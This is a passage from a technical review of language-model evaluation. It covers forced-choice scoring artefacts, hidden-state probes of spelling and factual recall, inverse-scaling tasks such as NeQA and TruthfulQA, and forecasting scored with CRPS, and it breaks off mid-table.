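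The identical rankings show that removing options doesn't always reorder models. But identical rankings are more likely with six models, some with very different scores, than with the larger group that Chandak and colleagues compared. The format test covered one day's news, with at most 150 questions per chatbot, so it couldn't reliably separate models with close scores. In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 differed by only 0.6 points.

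### Letters scored before the reasoning

Forced choice can also make a model look much worse than it is. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. Their main test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4,241 school science questions from the ScienceQA collection. With an ordinary prompt, forced choice among the option letters gave 80.8% accuracy. They then added "Let me think step by step." to the end of the prompt and compared the letters at the next token, before the model had written any reasoning. Accuracy fell to 45.5%, and the model chose A on 94% of the questions.

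When the model could write its reasoning before its answer was extracted, accuracy returned to 75.2%. That figure counts 215 responses without a readable answer as wrong. About 79% of the remaining responses were right, close to the original score. The added sentence had therefore lowered the score because the scorer looked for a final answer where the prompt had asked for an explanation, not because the model had become worse at the questions.

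Most obviously, the sentence moved probability from the letters to words such as "First" and "Let". On the questions with images, the letters' total probability fell by a factor of 14. This alone can't change a forced choice, which compares the letters only with one another. Even with the ordinary prompt, the letters' total probability was only about two in a hundred million, and forced choice still got 83.5% of these questions right.

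The harm came from a change in how the model ranked the answer letters. The right answer's probability changed little when it was the first option, but usually fell sharply when it came later. On one question, the model gave the right answer, C, a probability of 0.904 with the ordinary prompt, but after the request for reasoning it gave A a probability of 0.980.

This is an extreme form of option-position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. To check for it, Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options five times. The model still chose the first option 93.5% of the time, although it was right only 40% of the time. Even with the ordinary prompt, it chose the first option 51.7% of the time. Rotating the right answer through all the positions, as Suzgun and colleagues did, stops this bias from raising the average score but doesn't correct the individual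 answers.

The first option always had the label A, so the shuffling couldn't show whether the bias was towards the position or the letter. "A" can also begin an English sentence, which might raise its logit when the prompt invites an explanation. Testing this would require giving the first option a different label.

Probes support the view that the model's hidden states still contained the answer. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each prompt on the final hidden state at the position where the letters were scored. The probes reached 84.3% accuracy with the ordinary prompt and 78.9% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Their advantage over forced choice grew from 3.5 points to 33.5, more than the small improvement that training on labelled questions might give any readout. In a smaller test, probe accuracy dropped to about chance when the researchers assigned the hidden states to the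 wrong questions.

Li and colleagues also adjusted only the model's output layer, using 3,000 examples, and raised forced-choice accuracy after the request from 45.5% to 70.9%. Both results suggest that most of the loss occurred between the hidden state and the letter logits. A constant correction to the logit for A might have recovered some of it, as a new cut-off did for the 0.6B model that always answered YES, but they don't report trying this.

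The results also contain a reversal between two sizes of the same model, which the paper doesn't discuss. AI2D is a set of questions about science diagrams.

| Test | Model size | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning requested, next token scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 3B | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| AI2D | 7B | 82.5% | 28.5% |
| ScienceQA with images | 3B | 80.1% | 58.1% |
| ScienceQA with images | 7B | 83.5% | 45.3% |

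The 7B model leads by about three points on both tests with the ordinary prompt. After the request for reasoning, it trails by 18 points on one and 13 on the other. A researcher who used only the reasoning prompt would report inverse scaling, and this time forced choice would be the cause. The comparison covers only two sizes from one family, so it doesn't show that larger models are generally more vulnerable.

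The effect also depends on the wording, the model and the test. Ending the prompt with "Reasoning:" lowered the 7B model's accuracy on ScienceQA by only 3.6 points, and the full sentence lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from another family, by only 3.1 points on the questions with images. On MMBench, another collection of questions about images, the full sentence raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.1%. A stronger preference for the first option could produce this rise if most right answers came first, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the first option there.

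## Probes of hidden states on recall, spelling and written conclusions

After the request for reasoning pushed the 7B Qwen model towards option A, a probe on its hidden states still recovered most of the right answers. A probe and a model's output will each be right on some questions that the other gets wrong, although researchers often describe a probe's successes as the model knowing more than it shows. On the logic test, Qwen3-4B answered 82 of 1,200 questions wrongly in writing. A probe that Villuri and colleagues had trained on other proofs got 52 of these (63.4%) right. Its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it also missed about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, for a net gain of about 22.

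### Training and testing a probe

A probe's test score can be misleading if it has memorised examples that also appear in the test. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to find the most frequent letter in a word. With a pool of about 100 words and a random split, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 100%, which was too high because it could memorise words that appeared in both the training and test sets. When they kept the test words out of training, it scored 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% from always giving the most common answer. That score was too low because the small pool left only about 26 words to train on. With 6,000 words, and the test words still held out, the probe scored 84.5%, compared with 25.6% from always giving the most common answer.

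A probe can also succeed by detecting a feature that only correlates with the answer. In the first version of a letter-counting task, long words tended to have higher counts, because a letter can't occur three times in a short word. A simple predictor given the word's length and its set of letters, but no hidden states, reached 67.6%, and the probes beat it in only 2 of 16 models. After Acharya and colleagues redesigned the questions to remove most of these clues, the probes beat it in 14.

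Controls like these can't show that the model uses the information a probe decodes. The hidden state for a question about Lima may contain the number of letters in "Lima", and a probe could decode that number even if it had no effect on what the model wrote about the city. To show that the model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes.

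### Spelling questions in 16 models

Acharya and colleagues studied spelling in 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes on a word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question about the word. In all 16 models, these probes identified the first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than the simple predictors. For the last letter, 73% of this advantage was already present in the numbers that represent the token before the first layer. A probe may therefore find the right letter because those numbers already contain information about the spelling, even if the model has not worked out an answer.

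When the prompt asked about the word, a second signal appeared in the later half of the network, at the position where the answer begins. This signal grew with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, a probe for the last letter beat the simple predictor by 25.7 points at that position, less than the 30.7 points it gained on the word's own tokens. In the 14B model Phi-4, the answer position gave the larger gain, 43.4 points compared with 34.4. The larger model may have computed more, combined information from several tokens, or put the same information into a form that a linear probe can decode more easily.

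The researchers then gave each model three worked examples and compared the probes at the answer position with forced choice. The table shows probe accuracy minus forced-choice accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Three smallest models | Three largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 42.4 | 1.3 |
| Word length | 23.7 | 3.9 |
| Most frequent letter | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Letter at a given position | 2.9 | −0.4 |
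| Letter before a given letter | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Count of a given letter | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Number of different letters | 13.9 | 14.8 |

For the last letter, the probes in the largest models were right 99% to 100% of the time, so forced choice must have been right about 98% of the time. In the smallest models, forced choice can't have averaged more than 57.6%, even if the probes were perfect. Forced choice therefore improved greatly with size, but the gap between the two methods shrank partly because the probes had almost no room to improve. If a probe scores 99.5% and forced choice scores 98.2%, they are 1.3 points apart, yet forced choice makes more than three times as many errors. When Acharya and colleagues measured the gap in log odds, which accounts for this ceiling, its relation to size was no longer significant (p = 0.24). They dropped the claim that the gap narrows, following a rule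 they had set in advance.

The other tasks show no common trend, and none of their individual trends remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The size of each gap is also hard to interpret, because each probe was trained on more than 500 labelled examples, while the model was given three. Some of the probe's lead may come from this extra data, and some from the answer format, which, as Hu and Frank argued, can be harder for small models.

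Mistakes in reading the output can also create a gap. An early version of the code read Gemma 2's answers at the wrong token, so Gemma 2 9B scored 9.8% on first letters, although it scored 100% when it wrote freely. Another error applied the network's final rescaling step twice before calculating the logits. This did not affect the probes but changed a median of 7% of the forced choices.

### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't write

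A model can get spelling from the input, but it has to learn a fact about a bus manufacturer in training. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of such a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, which resembles an AUC for a single question. The score can come from the model's output or from a probe on its hidden states. In the paper's terms, a model has hidden knowledge when the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the output.

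One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three pairs in the correct order. Ranking them by the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether each answer was right put five in the correct order, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

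The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled responses to each. The probe's score averaged 40% higher in relative terms than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

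A misplaced cut-off can't explain this result, because the ranking doesn't depend on the cut-off. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the "True" score had no such training. The probe also reads hidden states that the model computes after receiving a candidate answer, so it measures recognition. Choosing the sampled response that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever the model had not produced it.

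Sampling took so much compute that Gekhman and colleagues used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues tested recall without using hidden states, so they could include stronger, closed models. Given the original passage, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. Without the passage or written reasoning, they could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. With reasoning, this share fell to 11% or 12%.

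The difference was largest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could complete the passage for 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those facts, respectively. When models designed to reason did so, they recovered 5% to 20% of the facts whose passages they could not complete, a much smaller share than for facts whose passages they could complete. This supports the view that the passage test detects something stored in the model, although a passage of about 100 words may also help the model infer the answer.

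Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be ordinary recall that depends on context. If so, a better prompt could bring out some of the answers that Gekhman and colleagues found only with a probe. Both studies provide evidence of a gap between recognising a fact and recalling it, but neither shows that the gap is wider in larger models.

### First tokens and full answers

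In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer inside models that were about to write a wrong one. They asked eight models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each. They counted a question as a failure if another word or number token scored higher than the first token of the listed answer.

Three methods were used to search the middle and later layers for the right token. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier hidden state. The second method first translates that state into the form it would have at the end of the network, then applies the output layer. The third is a trained probe. A failure counted as readable only if the right token scored above those of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, so detecting that a birthplace was a city would not be enough.

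Llama 3.1 8B failed on 358 questions. The right token was readable in 36.0% of these with the logit lens, 42.5% with the translated states and 30.2% with the trained probe. A probe with random labels found it in 12.6%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine answers. In all eight models, the trained probe beat the random one by at least 13.8 points, so the hidden states contain some of the missing answers. But the three methods often found the right token on different questions, and all three found it in only 13.4% of Llama's failures.

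Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state to favour the right token. That token's logit is the product of two numbers, the length of its output weights and the extent of the hidden state h in their direction u. If the extent is π on a failed question and T is its median on questions the model got right, the edit is

h′ = h + (T − π)u

For example, if π is 3, T is 5 and the weights have length 2, the token's logit rises from 6 to 10. The model then begins with that token unless another token still has a higher logit.

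With this edit, Llama 3.1 8B began with the right token on 84.6% of the failed questions, but its full answer was right on only 38.0%. Across the eight models, the first token was right 82.7% to 92.5% of the time and the full answer 30.5% to 38.0% of the time. An equally large edit in a random direction almost never produced the right first token.

In Ruscio and Thompson's counts, Llama began with the right token on 142 questions without the edit and completed the answer correctly on 124 of them, or 87%. With the edit, it began correctly on about 303 of the 358 questions it had failed, and completed at most 136 of those answers correctly, or 45%. The first group probably contains easier facts, but the low completion rate after the edit suggests that on most of the failed questions the model did not have a whole answer ready that needed only the right first token.

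The direction of the edit also depends on the right answer. A similar push would probably make the model begin with many wrong answers too, so a high success rate is weak evidence of what the model knew. Readable failures were harder to repair. When Ruscio and Thompson matched them with unreadable failures that had similar logit margins in Llama 3.1 8B, the edit worked on 75.2% of the readable failures and 91.5% of the unreadable ones.

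They repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 base models. The share of failures that the edit repaired rose from 47.0% at 0.6B to 85.4% at 14B, with a slight dip at 8B. But the share in which the trained probe could read the right answer stayed between 25% and 28%. The probe results therefore give no sign that larger models more often contain the right answer without writing it, although commitment failures make up a growing share of errors on a looser measure.

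An earlier version of the study had the same double-rescaling error as the spelling study. For Qwen2.5-3B, the miscalculated logits gave the model's actual top token on only 16% of the prompts checked, and the edit almost never seemed to work. In the corrected version, the edit worked on 90.7% of failures, though the prompts and the selection of questions had also changed.

### Clues in the written text

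In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of proofs themselves and used a probe to predict whether each conclusion was right. Here the hidden states also reflect the text the model is producing, including its length and whether it breaks off, so the researchers built a second predictor for comparison from ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

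The researchers first labelled conclusions by whether they contained the expected keywords. In a transfer test, on material outside the training set, the text features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. The researchers then replaced the keyword labels with the judgments of two strong language models, which agreed on 99% to 100% of cases. For the 4B model, the text features reached 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Combining the two gave no improvement. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so the text alone revealed most of the errors.

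The keyword labels had created a false internal signal. Suppose the keywords for the weather proof are "heavy rain", "temperatures" and "airport". A long, rambling response is more likely than a short one to contain all three, and "heavy rain does not occur" contains the first despite being wrong. A probe can then predict the label from response length without detecting whether the conclusion is right. With the judges' strict labels, the share of correct conclusions fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the conclusions that had passed the keyword test were wrong by the judges' standard.

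Probes did no better on hidden states from before the model began to write. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all of these probes in the transfer test. Villuri and colleagues note that the hidden states may still have contained information about correctness. But a probe's success in this kind of experiment can't show that they did, because visible features predict the result just as well.

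Cutting every response at the same point removes length as a clue. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Among responses that had not given an answer after 48 tokens, the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the average and lowest log probabilities of those tokens. Only 45 of these 412 responses led to a wrong answer, so the estimate is uncertain. Features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states, but the hidden states kept some signal when comparing two answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't explain.

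The ranking test of Gekhman and colleagues has the same strength because it compares answers to the same question. A classifier given only the text of the question and the candidate answer would be a useful further control. The spelling results that beat the word-only predictors also hold up, and so does the finding that some factual answers can be read from the hidden states when the model fails to give them, because same-type alternatives and random labels rule out the simplest explanations. On the logic test, the best evidence is that the probe succeeded on foils it could identify only with the premises.

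Even a well-controlled probe may be less accurate than the model's output. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used mass-mean probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Such a probe averages the hidden states of each class and classifies a new sentence by how far it lies along the direction from one average to the other. To check that the probes weren't just detecting probable sentences, they trained some on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 points in any model. But at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the models' own probabilities were up to 13.4 points more accurate than the probe, mainly in small models. In some larger models the probe led by up to 6.9 points. For last letters, by contrast, the probe's lead was greatest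 in small models.

### Changing the hidden state

Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the readable information affects the output. In 60 readable failures per model, they removed the direction that represented the right token at the layer where that token was easiest to read. This lowered the token's final margin over the strongest competing token by an average of 1.4 to 3.5 logits, depending on the model. Removing a random direction changed the margin by less than 0.1. They treat the selection of these failures as provisional because they matched records by question text, but the Qwen3 runs, which used record numbers, gave similar results.

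The readable information therefore contributed to the output, but too weakly to determine the answer. Part of the drop is expected, though, because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives. Anything a researcher removes halfway through is also missing at the end unless a later layer restores it, so the result doesn't show that the later layers used the information to work out an answer.

Another experiment used pairs of prompts that asked the same question in two formats, only one of which led the model to answer correctly. The researchers copied the hidden state three quarters of the way through the network from the successful prompt into the failing one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this produced the right first token in 88.9% of 45 pairs, compared with 2.2% when the state came from a different question. The last quarter of the network can evidently use the fact when the hidden state contains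 it. However, the copied state came from the successful prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer was present under the failing one.

A more direct test would be to learn a correction from one set of questions and apply it to others without using their answers. On the logic test, a researcher could strengthen the probe's direction in the hidden state and check whether the model writes "NO" more often for foils but not for valid conclusions. The gain would have to exceed what a random direction or a new cut-off achieves. For factual questions, the score should be the share of full answers that are correct. Running the same test on models of several sizes from one family, with the same number of training examples for each, would show whether larger models leave more usable information out of their answers.

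## Inverse scaling under other prompts and formats

The 8B Qwen model scored lower on the logic test in free text but not under forced choice. Other drops in accuracy with model size first appeared under forced choice, where unreadable answers and long explanations can't be the cause. Some of these drops depend on the prompt or the scoring rule instead.

### Eleven prize-winning tasks

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and drew 99 entries. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, which all received third prizes because none met the criteria for a higher one. The organisers tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind as well as public ones, so that entrants couldn't tailor a task to the quirks of one model family. They also had people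 answer a sample of each task's questions, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

Ten of the winning tasks used forced choice. The eleventh, Prompt Injection, measured the probability the model assigned to the right continuation, so a model can score worse just by assigning more probability to a wrong one.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
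|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | 4 | The model must end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but the familiar ending is "fonder" |
| Unwanted imitation | 1 | The model must judge a valid form of argument that people often get wrong |
| Distractor task | 4 | The model must answer a question containing "not", but answers it as if "not" were missing |
| Misleading examples | 2 | The model must judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet happened to win |

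These are hypotheses based on the content of the tasks and the shape of the results. A simpler explanation for Modus Tollens, the one task under unwanted imitation, could be that small models favor "Yes" and large models favor "No", whatever the question. A typical question says that if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. It then asks whether it is correct to conclude that he has no pet. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". Small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%. The large models may have learned a human error, but a shift in preference from "Yes" to "No" would give the same scores, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. The test has no invalid arguments, so nobody can calculate an AUC to distinguish between the two explanations.

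### Questions containing "not"

NeQA, another winner, added "not" to multiple-choice questions. One became "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options dog and pigeon. Small models scored about 50%, as expected from random guessing. Many larger ones scored well below 50%, apparently because they had learned that a beagle is a dog but did not account for the "not".

The creators of NeQA developed this explanation in a later paper. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, divide the task into answering the original question and understanding the negation. Suppose a model gets a share a of the original questions right and reverses its answer because of the "not" on a share s of questions, whether or not it knows the answer. Its accuracy on the negated questions is then

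accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

A small model with a = 0.55 and s = 0 scores 45%. A medium model with a = 0.90 and s = 0 scores only 10%, because its answers reflect more knowledge but still don't account for the "not". A large model with a = 0.95 and s = 0.90 scores 86%. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises, although neither ability gets worse.

Zhang and colleagues measured the second ability by asking models whether a sentence and its negation were the same or different. Accuracy on this task stayed low up to a certain model size and then rose steeply, while accuracy on the original questions rose steadily. The steep rise came at a smaller model size when the prompt included the fact that negated sentences differ from the originals.

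The trend on NeQA also depended on the prompt. As models grew, accuracy fell in three of four model families when the prompt was a plain question, but rose in all four when it included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3's accuracy fell with the plain question, was U-shaped with a hint, and rose with the worked examples. The hint was an instruction to choose the wrong answer to the un-negated question whenever a negation appeared, which supplied the step the model was missing. The worked examples supplied the same step and also changed the format, from comparing the probabilities of A and B to extracting an answer from the model's text. The results show that the large models could answer correctly with help, but not which part of the help raised accuracy.

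Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on only 100 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points. They drew the questions from groups in which accuracy on the original versions clearly rose with model size. On such questions, any family of models that ignores "not" must show inverse scaling. This selection works for testing the explanation, but it exaggerates how much negation in general would hurt larger models.

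### Larger models and a single worked example

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. With the original prompts and scoring, accuracy on six tasks fell and then rose as the models grew, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Accuracy rose throughout on one task and still fell on the other four.

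The largest model can still do poorly when the scaling curve is U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on NeQA, on the familiar-quotation task (Memo Trap), and on a task that required repeating sentences with their mistakes intact. With only four model sizes, the upturn in a curve may also depend on a single model.

Wei and colleagues then put one worked example before each question, chosen at random from the same task. Of the four tasks on which accuracy had still been falling as models grew, three became U-shaped and one became flat, so none of the 11 now showed a decline across the full range of model sizes. The example also raised the 540B model's accuracy on all four. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so its lower accuracy without an example can't mean that it lacked the ability to do better.

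The cause is still unclear, because an example can help in several ways. One prize task asks for a sequence of alternating symbols that ends "unexpectedly", and an example shows what that means. An example can also recentre a model's margins, as it did for the 0.6B model that always answered YES, or improve the ranking of the answers. Wei and colleagues report accuracies, which can't separate these effects. They suggest that medium-sized models are misled by a distractor task that larger ones learn to ignore, but say they did not test this.

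Adding written reasoning to the example made accuracy rise with model size on four tasks, including NeQA. On Modus Tollens, every model scored close to 100%, even the smallest. These scores are weak evidence of logical ability, because a model could get full marks by always answering "Yes", and Wei and colleagues suspect that the 1B model is too small to benefit much from written reasoning.

McKenzie and colleagues gave Anthropic and DeepMind models up to 72 examples, which improved the trend with model size on most tasks. But accuracy on Memo Trap still declined at larger sizes in Anthropic's models, and extra examples lowered every tested model's score on a task about rounding to significant figures. GPT-4 later did nearly perfectly on several of the prize tasks, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Of the prize tasks, Memo Trap has the strongest evidence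 of a lasting decline, at least among models up to 2023.

### TruthfulQA in two formats

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, had already measured accuracy falling as models grew, using two answer formats. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the main test, models wrote full sentences under greedy decoding and the researchers judged whether each answer was true. In the second, a program calculated the probability the model gave each of several true and false reference answers, and the score was the true answers' share of the total probability.

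Accuracy fell with size in both free-text and multiple-choice formats. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than the smallest in free text and 12% less truthful in multiple choice. The human judges and the models' phrasing therefore can't fully explain the fall in free text.

The drop in truthfulness as models grow still overstates what the small models knew when answering in free text, because Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a false statement as truthful, including "No comment". Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave more informative answers overall. Different prompts for the 175B model changed how often it was truthful, but not how often it was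 both truthful and informative. A prompt that makes a model more cautious can therefore raise its truthfulness without producing more answers that are both true and informative.

In multiple choice, vague answers no longer earn credit, but no model did significantly better than guessing. As on NeQA, the small models scored higher mostly because they were closer to chance, while the larger ones tended to choose wrong answers.

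The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on it and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 more without testing them. They didn't use GPT-Neo/J to filter questions, so its decline is better evidence, though models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. Larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception, so the form is unlikely to be the main cause.

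Lin and colleagues report that models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher, did better on TruthfulQA but remained far below the human score of 94%. They credit the improvement to new methods introduced with these models, so it doesn't show the effect of size alone. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the tasks on which others had found U-shaped scaling.

### Forecasts that follow growth too far

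In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast series that grow faster and faster and may suddenly turn. The more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. The study mostly compares models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than by parameter count.

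For each series, a model gave five numbers called quantiles. The highest, p90, is a value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The researchers joined the five numbers into a curve F, where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. They scored the curve against the actual outcome y with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the yes/no question of whether the outcome will be above z. CRPS adds up these scores over all possible values of z, and a lower CRPS is better.

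A Brier score can't exceed 1, but CRPS has no upper limit. Each quantile contributes a pinball loss to CRPS. For p90, this loss is 0.1 for every unit the forecast is too high and 0.9 for every unit it is too low. Suppose 500 people catch a disease. A model with a p90 of 1,000 has a loss of 50, and one with a p90 of 100,000 has a loss of 9,950. If 100,000 people had caught it, the first model's loss would have been 89,100 and the second's would have been 0. The higher forecast has a lower average loss only if the outcome reaches 100,000 more than 10% of the time.

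The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy at long range. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. The input in these tests was only numbers, except in the strategy game, where it was a written report.

| Series | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, seven horizons ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
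| US house prices from 2006 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| US influenza in recent seasons | +0.14 |

At short range, the more capable models did better on both the game (+0.67) and measles (+0.64). The straight-line series show that a sudden drop alone doesn't cause the reversal. The long-range correlations for the game and measles stayed negative when the researchers left out any one company's models, though several then lost statistical significance.

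Merrill and colleagues explain that the more capable models detect fast growth and extrapolate it further. Their p90 rises while their p10 stays about the same, so the penalty is large when growth stops. As on NeQA, a model gets worse by acquiring one skill without another, in this case detecting growth without predicting its end. A weaker model may score better because it did not detect the growth. The simulated epidemics all turned before the end of the longest forecast, so a steep extrapolation could never help. The researchers did not test fast growth that continued, where a steep extrapolation would help.

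The Llama 3.1 family gives the only direct evidence about model size. Each model in the family also produced its forecasts differently, by continuing a list of numbers ten times without any instruction. The table shows the median CRPS over 100 series, 210 steps ahead.

| Model | Simulated epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B, instruction-tuned | 230 | 6.4 |
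| 405B, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B, instruction-tuned | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and instruction tuning both made the epidemic forecasts worse. The comparison uses medians, so a few absurd forecasts can't explain the difference. At 16 steps ahead, the four models still performed similarly. Continuing a bare list of numbers is an unusual task for an instruction-tuned model, which may have added to its errors, but the same models handled straight-line growth well.

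The decline across all the models depends on the scoring rule. On the game questions where a quantity could shrink, the correlation was −0.51 under CRPS. It was +0.50 under the Brier score when Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into yes/no predictions about whether the outcome would exceed the median. For measles, the Brier correlation was positive at every threshold they tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, so the loss in CRPS must come mostly from values above the 90th percentile.

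Merrill and colleagues say that high p90s (90th-percentile forecasts) hurt the capable models' scores most in the many quiet measles seasons. But 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the average model's p90, when 90% should have, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. Since most forecasts were too low, the capable models' worse average scores must come from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. At least three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while some of the best were near 400. The more capable models were worse for someone who could be ruined by one wild forecast, but better for someone who only needs to know whether cases will pass a set level.

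Changing the prompt also changed the results. Naming the country and the start date moved the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, which removed the decline. One sentence stating that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the 20-week measles correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. A general warning that the trend might not continue had little effect on the COVID-19 or hyperinflation results. Part of the problem with bare numbers is that nothing in them shows that they count people, whose total is finite.

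For hyperinflation, naming the country and period in the prompt had no effect, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the episodes. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Hyperinflation is the clearest case of a decline that persisted after the prompt supplied the context, but the evidence covers only 12 episodes.

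### Questions about images, split into small groups

In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues looked for inverse scaling within ordinary benchmarks for models that accept images as well as text. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions, which the benchmarks sort into subtasks such as organic chemistry or finding the missing piece of a picture. For each subtask and each pair of models from the same family, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted the number that only the larger one got right. They treated a difference of at least five, on a subtask with at least 20 questions, as a case of inverse scaling.

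The study found 375 cases of inverse scaling in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Chance alone could produce many of these. Suppose two models are equally good and disagree on 26 questions, a typical number among the study's weaker cases. The comparison counts as a case if the smaller model wins at least 16 of the 26, which has a 16% chance of happening. At that rate, chance would produce all 375 cases if the two models were equally good in about 22% of the comparisons. If the larger model is better and wins 60% of disagreements on average, the smaller one still has about a 2% chance of winning at least 16.

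Luck can't explain the 16 cases that remained statistically significant after correction for all 10,434 comparisons. In each, the smaller model led by at least 16 questions. Some of the other 359 cases are probably real too, but the counts aren't enough to identify them. By the same test, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

Thirteen subtasks had cases in at least three of the four families. We would expect only about four such subtasks if each family's affected subtasks were a random selection from the 222 that were large enough to count, so the repetition adds some evidence. The comparison is rough because some subtasks have many more questions than others, and so more chances to reach a difference of five.

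Saxena and colleagues also report that accuracy was non-monotone in 87% of the 171 family and subtask pairs that contained a case. Accuracy declined steadily in the other 22 or so pairs. Of these, 20 must come from Molmo 2, which has only two sizes, so any decline is steady. In the three families with more sizes, accuracy almost never fell at every step. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest model in each of those families, they found just 9 cases in 666 comparisons. Most of the declines are therefore dips somewhere along the range.

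Some of the larger models are mixtures of experts. Qwen3-VL 30B, for example, counts as larger than the 4B model but uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Requiring the larger model to use at least twice as many parameters per token as the smaller one left 239 cases.

Saxena and colleagues rearranged the answer options in six of the strongest cases, all from the BLINK benchmark, to check whether the order mattered. The smaller model was still more accurate every time. The table shows accuracy for four of these cases, smaller model first, with the original order rerun and then reversed.

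| Subtask | Models | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
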